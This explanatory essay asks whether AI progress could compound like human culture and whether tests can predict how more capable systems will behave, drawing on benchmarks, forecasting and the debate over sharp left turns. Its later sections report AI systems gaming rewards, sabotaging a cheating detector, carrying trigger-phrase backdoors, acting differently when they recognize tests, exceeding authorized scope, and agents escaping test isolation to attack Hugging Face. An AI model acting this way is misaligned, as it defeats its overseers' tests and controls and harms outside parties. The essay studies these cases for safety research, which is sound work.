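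The same article describes a project in which Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to a full solution after more than 800 hours of combined work. Two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. But agents can work in parallel, and a company can add agents far more easily than researchers.

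In Henrich's model, a larger group of learners develops more skill, but a thousand AI agents would add less skill than a thousand people if the agents are copies of one model that tend to make the same mistakes. But agents can copy a program exactly, while Henrich's learners usually end up less skilled than the person they imitate.

### A steady index and sudden test results

If AI had begun to accumulate knowledge as humans did, its overall ability should be rising faster and faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch gave GPT-5 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 or 15 points a year that Epoch reports for the period since 2024.

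Scores on some individual tests rose much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among leading models when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September under the foundation's standard conditions.

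These results can all come from steady progress. In a simple model of testing, a system's chance of solving a problem depends on the difference between its ability, *C*, and the problem's difficulty, *D*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - D)}}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{k(C-D)}$$

The constant *k* sets how sharply success depends on ability. The right-hand formula gives the odds of success, which grow by the same factor every month if ability rises steadily. A system that starts at a 0.5% success rate and triples its odds each month will score about 1.5%, 4%, 12%, 29% and 55% over the next five months. The score rises slowly at first and then quickly, even though ability rises at the same pace throughout.

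The ARC-AGI-3 scores fit this pattern fairly well if we treat them as chances of success. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, or roughly a tripling per month in both periods. Three scores from two companies can't establish a law, and developers may have trained later models on similar puzzles. But the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% doesn't by itself show that the underlying ability jumped.

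An index of many tests rises more smoothly than a single test score because, while scores on one test shoot up, older tests have little room left for improvement and harder ones have hardly moved. But a smooth index can hide important changes, since equal gains on the index can differ in practical importance. One more point might, for example, enable a system to work unsupervised for a week.

Astra's other ARC-AGI-3 result bears more directly on accumulation. On the day it scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own features for managing its context, the material available to a model as it works. The same network produced both scores, so much of the difference may come from how well it kept track of what it had already found out. But the improvement took place within a single test, so it does not show that a model can build on its discoveries for months.

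METR's measurements of how long a task AIs can complete also show faster growth. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large part of spending on computing power. If so, part of the faster growth came from scaling up a promising method that had started small, which a company can do only once.

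### Whether AI research feeds itself

AI research is the most likely place for a feedback loop like the one in human culture. The Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, its Claude models lead 26% of its research and development, up from below 1% in February. "Lead" here means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the newspaper that earlier efforts to have models improve AI systems brought minor gains without big creative leaps.

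Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in mid-2026 as in 2024. The company surveyed 130 employees, who typically estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks such figures probably overstate the real gain. Its analysis had earlier found no sustained twofold speed-up in its progress.

METR reached a different conclusion in November, after an 11-week investigation at the company. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* give the main figures:

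| What METR measured or asked | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same growth under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when models from other developers are included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | about 80%, tentatively |
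| Average productivity that users of the best internal model reported | about 12 times what it would be without AI |

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agrees with many of the conclusions but says "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is helping. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full, he defends the redactions partly by arguing that the details would help competitors go faster.

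Including unreleased models affects the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that once internal models are included, one can no longer say that progress took one step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace, as someone looking only at public models could argue. The internal models may also explain why Epoch's public index looks steadier than Anthropic's own version.

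The gap between a twelvefold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress is large, even allowing for exaggeration. Bottlenecks could explain it. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/12}$$

With *p* at 45%, the overall speed-up is only about 1.7. This happens to match the part of Anthropic's acceleration that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes to AI, based on METR's figures. The work that stays slow might include waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

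OpenAI's figures from November suggest that judgement is still one of the slow parts. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of such tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. They succeeded at 79% of the work on monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work on writing software to run finished models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which would account for part of the rise.

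For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers responsible for the main stage of training credited people with every central idea they named, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams that worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all their ideas. This is a small sample of recollections, but it concerns finding new ideas that others can build on, which is the part of research that human culture depends on most.

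*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that picks apples. A robot that can reach the lower branches picks many apples on its first day but has few left to pick on the second unless its reach grows. A burst of improvements after a new model arrives therefore doesn't show that progress will keep accelerating.

### When the loop would sustain itself

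Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. The rate at which they improve it is *Ȧ*, and *C* stands for AI capabilities. Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first variable caused by a 1% change in its second. With the number of researchers and the computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

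$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. The product measures the feedback loop in which better algorithms make better AI models, which then find more improvements. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first term is 0.3, that 1% better algorithms raise capabilities by 0.5%, and that 1% better capabilities speed up discovery by 1%. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, so algorithms keep improving but their percentage growth slows. If 1% better capabilities sped up discovery by 1.5% instead, the total would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.05 and growth would accelerate.

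Using the limited data available, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the gain since coding agents appeared at about 9% per point. At 16 points a year, a 9% gain per point would multiply research productivity fourfold in a year, while a 15% gain would multiply it more than ninefold. So the loop seems too weak to sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

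METR's later finding is consistent with this estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, but the company's compute was still growing. The condition for self-sustaining progress is about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might improve more at AI research than at other work, in which case the loop could speed up while its effects on the wider world lagged behind.

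Forecasters have nevertheless responded strongly. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, there will be an AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than all its human researchers. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

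### Observations that would decide it

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is much smaller than the speedup humans went through. The growth rate of world population has been more than 400 times as high since 1800 as it was before farming. That change took about 12,000 years, though, and population is only a rough measure of power. AI progress has sped up within a year or so and might speed up again, but so far developers have had time to measure the change while it was happening.

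The human case is also about where the new abilities came from. If an AI becomes more capable because its developers trained it with more computing power and better algorithms, its rise is fast but not very human-like. The following results would be more informative:

| What to observe | For a human-like jump | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress with staff and computing power held constant | It keeps speeding up | It slows as the easy improvements run out |
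| Source of the central research ideas | AIs supply most of them, and later AIs build on them | People keep supplying most of them |
| Abilities in fields nobody trained for | They rise along with AI research | They stay well behind |
| A finished model with saved notes | Later copies do far better than the first, with no plateau | The notes soon stop helping |

Developers could run the last test now. They would have many copies of one finished model work in an unfamiliar field, one after another, without changing its parameters. Each copy would read the notes left by earlier copies and add its own findings. A second group of copies would work for the same number of hours without notes. If the notes helped at first and then stopped helping, the model would have reached its knowledge ceiling, like the imaginary meerkats. If the hundredth copy were still pulling further ahead of the second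 group, the model would have something close to cumulative culture, and its abilities could keep growing without further training.

Slower progress over the next few years would be harder to interpret, because companies may decide to hold back, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged in September. A slowdown would count against a human-like jump only if developers were still trying to go as fast as they could.

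## Can tests predict what a more capable system will do?

METR could measure the recent speed-up in AI research while it was happening. Developers also need to know how their next system will behave, which they judge mostly by testing the systems they already have. Soares and Yudkowsky use early humans to argue that such tests can mislead. 100,000 years ago, someone could have studied thousands of people in Africa for years without seeing a city, a condom or a rocket. Tests of today's AI may similarly miss what later systems will do.

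### What an ancient observer could have known

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, thinks the observer would have done fairly well. In a comment on Sotala's post about natural selection, she quotes a passage from her essay *AI pause will likely backfire* about an anthropologist who visits early humans. The anthropologist would have noticed empathy, a parenting instinct and a desire for revenge, but would not have said that people were trying to have as many babies as possible. The anthropologist might also have correctly predicted that these traits would last, because reward systems in the brain produce them.

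A commenter on Byrnes's story of Ev makes a similar point about pain, noting that people still avoid injury even though the danger now comes from cars. The commenter expects that an AI trained equally well would do some wild things after a large gain in ability, but would not kill everyone to use their atoms, because almost all AI training will discourage killing people.

Here is how some plausible forecasts would have turned out:

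| Forecast made 100,000 years ago | Result |
|---|---|
| Parents will look after their children | Held |
| People will feel for one another and avenge wrongs | Held |
| People will avoid pain and injury | Held, even with new dangers |
| People will like sweet and fatty food | Held |
| People who eat what they like will stay healthy | Failed once sugar became cheap |
| Couples who have sex for years will have many children | Failed with modern contraception |
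| People will live in small bands and forage | Failed after farming began |
| No group will be able to harm people on another continent | Failed |

The forecasts were right about what people want but wrong about what happens when people act on it, and developers need to predict both. Revenge, Belrose's own example, shows why. People want revenge much as they always did, but for most of the past it led to a killing or a feud between neighbours, and since 1945 it could lead to a nuclear attack. The anthropologist would have predicted the desire correctly without foreseeing that danger.

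Belrose also chose her examples knowing how history turned out. An anthropologist without that knowledge would have written a longer list, and might have included habits that later weakened, such as sharing every large kill with the whole camp. Human brains changed little in the meantime, which made the forecast easier, whereas an AI company's next model may have a different design and different training data.

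### Two machines argue about early humans

In October 2025 Yudkowsky published a long dialogue about the safety of "fleshlings". He describes the dialogue as nonfiction in a fictional frame. Its speakers, Klurl and Trapaucius, are machines that build space stations. Trapaucius once seeded a planet with a simple self-copying chemical. When he last visited, 20,000 years before the story, he found creatures with bows and arrows. Klurl worries that they may have become dangerous.

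Trapaucius extends the trend in his data on the fleshlings' abilities and expects little change. They took about a million years to get from fire to bows, they could not multiply 64-bit numbers even after a lifetime of examples, and none of them lives long enough to learn every skill needed to build a nuclear weapon. Klurl answers that these limits apply to a single fleshling without tools. Fleshlings could divide the work so that nobody had to understand all of it, and they could use outside help to do their sums. When the machines arrive, the planet has thousands of nuclear weapons.

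They argue for longer about motives. Machine parents build their children to accept correction, a trait the story spells "korrigibility". Trapaucius has seen fleshling children obey their parents, so he expects the whole species to obey him as its creator and hand over its precious metals. He blames any disobedience on faulty brains. Klurl thinks the children may have something else, such as love, imitation and respect, which would often make a child obey a parent but might not make anyone obey a stranger in a spaceship. Everything Trapaucius has observed fits both explanations.

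Klurl adds some arithmetic. Suppose natural selection favoured korrigibility by ten to one over any single alternative, but there were 1,000 good alternatives. The chance of korrigibility would then be

$$\frac{10}{10 + 1000} \approx 1\%$$

With only ten alternatives and odds of a trillion to one, korrigibility would be almost certain. So Trapaucius has to show that the pressure he names towards obedience is strong enough to outweigh all the alternatives combined. But Klurl's numbers are invented too, and one reader complained that the dialogue never grounds them in anything real.

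As a test, the machines then seize a woman and tell her to answer some sums correctly and others incorrectly, so that they can learn which bodily signs go with lying. She guesses what they are doing and tenses her muscles whenever they ask for a wrong answer. Later, she can mislead them without showing the signs they have learned to look for. Trapaucius takes her answers as proof that he was right.

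Several readers thought the story was rigged. One pointed out that Klurl's supposedly arbitrary examples, such as love, are things we already know to be true of humans, so he seems to foresee more than his reasoning supports. A defender replied that Klurl mostly tells Trapaucius not to rule things out.

Another reader objected that optimists about current chatbots think developers' training has selected a behaviour the model had already learned about from human text, following instructions, and that this behaviour will carry over well enough to be useful. Unlike Trapaucius, they don't think any mind would naturally obey its maker. The reader compares this to Newton's theory of gravity, which is slightly wrong but was good enough for landing on the Moon. The dialogue doesn't really answer this objection, because Trapaucius drilled some fleshlings in games and arithmetic but never trained them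 to obey him. Its warning about evidence still applies, though, because many different motives could produce the same record of obedience, and extending that record doesn't show which motive is behind it.

### What 3,000 clean trials can establish

Suppose a developer tests a system in 3,000 situations, drawn at random from those it will meet in use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is given by

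$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 0.1% of the time. When there are no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

Even a much lower failure rate can matter. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a model may handle billions of queries a day after release. A system that failed once in a million queries would fail about 1,000 times in a billion, but a test of 3,000 trials would have a 99.7% chance of finding no failures.

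The researchers found a way to estimate such rare failures. They took many prompts and measured how often each one led the model to give a harmful answer, in some cases by sampling a large number of answers. They then looked only at the riskiest prompts and found that the risk grew in a regular way as they tried more prompts. If *p*ₘₐₓ(*n*) is the chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest of *n* prompts, the pattern is roughly

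$$-\ln p_{\max}(n) \approx a\,n^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants that the researchers fit to the data. With made-up numbers, suppose the riskiest of 900 prompts gets a harmful answer once in 22,000 tries, which makes the left-hand side 10, and suppose *b* is 0.1. For 90,000 prompts, the left-hand side falls to 10 × 100⁻⁰·¹, or about 6.3. The riskiest prompt would then get a harmful answer about once in 550 tries.

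*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that 86% of its forecasts in tests about dangerous information came within a factor of ten of the true risk. It also forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions, with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods. According to the paper, the closest earlier work had forecast only the chance of a single specific token.

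This method extends a test to more prompts of the same kind, given to the same model, but not to a new kind of situation. Suppose 5% of the situations a system meets after release are unlike anything in its 3,000 trials. It might fail in all of those situations, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 0.1% + 5%, about 5.1%. Another 30,000 trials of the old kind would hardly lower that figure. Similarly, watching 3,000 more families would not have helped the ancient observer, because none of them had contraceptives.

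### Whether a turn gives warning

Tests might still help if dangerous behaviour leaves traces before it appears, as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued it might in a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum. They looked at seven tasks on which language models had seemed to improve suddenly once they reached a certain size. The share of correct answers jumped, but the probability that models assigned to the correct answer had been rising smoothly. They suggested measuring the probability of worrying behaviours, such as seeking power, in the same way. If it rises with model size, developers have a warning before any model acts that way. Perez and Nanda later clarified that this could show whether a sharp left turn is coming, but not when.

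*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a similar finding by Schaeffer and colleagues about adding two four-digit numbers. Models suddenly became able to give exactly the right answer, while the number of wrong digits fell gradually. Suppose the answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently with probability *q*. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *q*⁵, which goes from 3% to 17% to 59% as *q* rises from 50% to 70% to 90%.

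One commenter on Perez and Nanda's post asked where on a smooth curve anyone should expect the jump, and noted that the post showed smooth curves only for tasks that jumped. If the curves are equally smooth for tasks on which models never improved, they can't be used to predict jumps. Another commenter mentioned results in which the probabilities of both right and wrong answers rose together and diverged only after a little over 10²² training operations. A rising probability of a bad behaviour might therefore mean only that the model was becoming more coherent in general.

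Test results also depend on how the model is prompted. With ordinary prompts, Google's PaLM models of every size scored about 50% on the Web of Lies task, no better than guessing. When researchers prompted them to reason step by step, scores rose from about 45% for small models to nearly 100% for large ones. Anyone who used only ordinary prompts would have missed this growing ability, much as Trapaucius did when he tested fleshlings without pen and paper.

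Deception is even harder to forecast, because nobody has a list of correct answers whose probability they could track. One commenter proposed an easy way to check whether forecasting works in general, which is to give a forecaster only the results of small models and see whether they can predict how large models did.

The usefulness of a warning also depends on when the turn comes. In *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, Adam Jermyn argues that an early turn, in weak systems, would give developers a lot of experience with alignment that seems fine and then fails. If the first turn comes near human level, they will have had no chance to study deception in practice. He suggests putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so researchers can see what happens.

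### Agents that kept their skill and missed the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran some of the first experiments of this kind. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the dangers skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

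"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" defines goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent scores poorly in new surroundings and its path there would be more probable if it were pursuing a goal than if it were not. An agent that crosses every pit but runs past the coin has kept its skill, unlike one that simply fails by falling into a pit.

Other games gave similar results. One agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. Another agent earned points for opening chests with keys and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

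Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Small variations helped less in a maze where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a small area near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as its guide until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was often slightly away from it.

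A test score from the same game could easily be mistaken for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the misplaced coin about 59% of the time, but an agent that couldn't see the coin ran into it 55.5% of the time. The small difference may come from better dodging. The paper also reports that an agent with a different learning method, which kept learning in the new levels without reward, did acquire the intended goal.

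These agents show that a system can keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, as Soares says, and that this can happen without any gain in ability, since only the position of a coin changed. But to prevent this, the researchers had to know which feature to vary, and they knew because they had designed the setup to cause the failure.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that language models can learn much more from training examples than the task they show. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as recommending that AI enslave people, while the original model did not answer this way.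 The effect, which they called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

In another version, the researchers trained the model on a mix of examples, some with a trigger phrase and insecure code, and the rest with normal code and no phrase. The model then gave harmful answers only when the phrase was present. A developer who didn't know the phrase could have run thousands of tests without finding anything wrong.

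Later work made the effect look more like a fixable flaw. In June 2025 OpenAI researchers traced it to patterns inside the network that correspond to a villainous character, and found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. Another group produced the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require a jump in capability.

Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025, from training closer to its own practice. Its researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones that allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. At about the same point, it began to do worse on every measure of misalignment they used, although nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on a tool for detecting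 such cheating, it tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time.

The researchers then trained the model on human preferences in the usual way, using chat-like questions. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in many longer tasks where it acted on its own. This is another case of distribution shift, and a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the misbehavior. The most effective remedy was to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated but mostly did not become misaligned in other ways.

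Both studies fit the claim that training can teach a model something other than what its trainers intend. They also count against the idea that goals simply fail to generalize, because a bad lesson spread from code to questions about humanity's future. If good lessons spread as easily, that would support Millidge and Pope, but the experiments don't show whether they do.

### Systems that recognize a test

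A developer learns little from tests if the system behaves differently whenever it notices it is being tested. In September 2025 the testing organization Apollo Research and OpenAI published a joint study of covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the share of cases in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

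The researchers also trained models to avoid covert actions. For OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often mentioned being tested, and further experiments showed that a model is less likely to act covertly when it thinks it is being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests.

The trial calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognizes a test, so that only the other trials are informative:

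| Share of tests the system recognizes | Informative trials out of 3,000 | Highest failure rate consistent with a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 20.6% | 2,382 | 0.13% |
| 90% | 300 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |

If a model recognizes 20.6% of the tests as tests, the results lose little of their value as evidence. If it recognizes 99%, it could pass every test and still fail in one of every eleven real situations. The true share may be higher than the model's written reasoning suggests, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down.

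This finding is closer to Soares's prediction than the game-agent results are. Nobody set out to teach the model to spot evaluations, yet it did so more often as training went on. But a model that mentions a test isn't necessarily hiding anything, since many tests look artificial and a careful person might say so too.

### July and September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for computer security skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

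During a test meant to measure what the agents could do, they attacked a real company. The test was designed to keep them isolated, but the isolation failed. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An evaluation can't give much warning if nobody is watching closely enough to see what happens.

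In September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests revealed the problem before the public got access, a kind of supervision that was absent from natural selection.

The episode's implications for future systems are less clear. The tests found a fault that the model displayed openly, but they don't measure how many faults it did not display. A clean result for a later model could mean either that OpenAI had fixed the problem or that the model had become better at recognizing tests. Still, internal tests can find serious problems, at least up to this level of ability. If the most capable systems always hid their faults, OpenAI would have found nothing to worry about.

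### Whether the pessimists' theory can fail a test

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask whether any test could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. They say that a theory about how training shapes motives should also make predictions about today's systems, so testing it shouldn't require an unfriendly superintelligence. In their view, Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes no such predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

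Barnett and colleagues argue that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never occurred in training, and hardly anyone catches a system plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is poor evidence, because training rewarded it and many different goals could produce it. Barnett and colleagues think the same objection could be raised about anyone's behaviour. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison people, but nobody takes the second idea seriously without specific evidence.

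We trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about people, including that poisoners are rare, but nobody has similar knowledge about the motives of advanced AI systems. The colleague also did not go through thousands of rounds of training that rewarded looking generous.

The book's online supplement lists six kinds of real AI misbehaviour, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on programming tasks and encouraging users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are recognizably human and most are rare, so they fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. A commenter replies that the distinction hardly matters for safety, since a single selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too.

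Another commenter defended arguments that don't rest on experiments. The commenter argued that if a person can think of a strategy for deceiving trainers that current models are too weak to carry out, we already have a reason to worry about stronger models, and that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, critics often dismiss it as artificial. That complaint is fair, but pessimists also tend to dismiss good behaviour as superficial, and no experiment can change anyone's mind if each side discounts the results it dislikes.

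Barnett and colleagues also reject the claim that developers get only one try. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle range where people can observe and correct problems. They note that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them and patching whatever went wrong. That history is good evidence about problems that users notice, but weaker evidence about problems like the hidden trigger phrase, which no user would have reported.

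Soares's OpenMind example contains a prediction that researchers could check, so the charge that the theory can't be tested is too strong. He expects training against wishful thinking to keep working as a system becomes more capable, and training to accept shutdown to fail. Researchers could give both kinds of training to a series of increasingly capable models and see how each holds up in unfamiliar situations. If both held up equally well, Soares could say that the turn had not come yet, but this reply would become less convincing each time he had to repeat it for a new model.

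### Outrunning alignment, or ordinary flaws?

A clear case of a sharp left turn would be a system whose good behaviour had held up in varied tests and then broke down because the system became more capable. None of the experiments and incidents fits that description completely:

| Case | What set off the failure | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | The researchers moved the coin | The training levels were too much alike |
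| Insecure code | New training examples | The examples taught a bad character |
| Cheating on programming tasks | Rewards for cheating | The scoring was easy to fool |
| Recognizing tests | Further training, possibly through greater ability | The tests looked artificial |
| Attack on Hugging Face | A test of hacking skill | Weak isolation and too little monitoring |

Every case has an explanation that an engineer could act on, and researchers found at least partial remedies for the first three. This favours Pope and Barnett, who expect developers to keep finding and fixing such problems.

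But a sharp left turn can also expose an ordinary flaw, since Soares expects a gain in ability to reveal faulty motives that were there all along. A model that fools the scoring of a programming exercise may have much the same flaw as a group of agents that broke into a company to learn how a test scored them. The flaw spoils an exercise in the first case, but the agents were more capable and could work together, and they harmed people outside the test. As with revenge, someone could have correctly identified the motive years earlier and still not have foreseen what a more capable system would do because of it.
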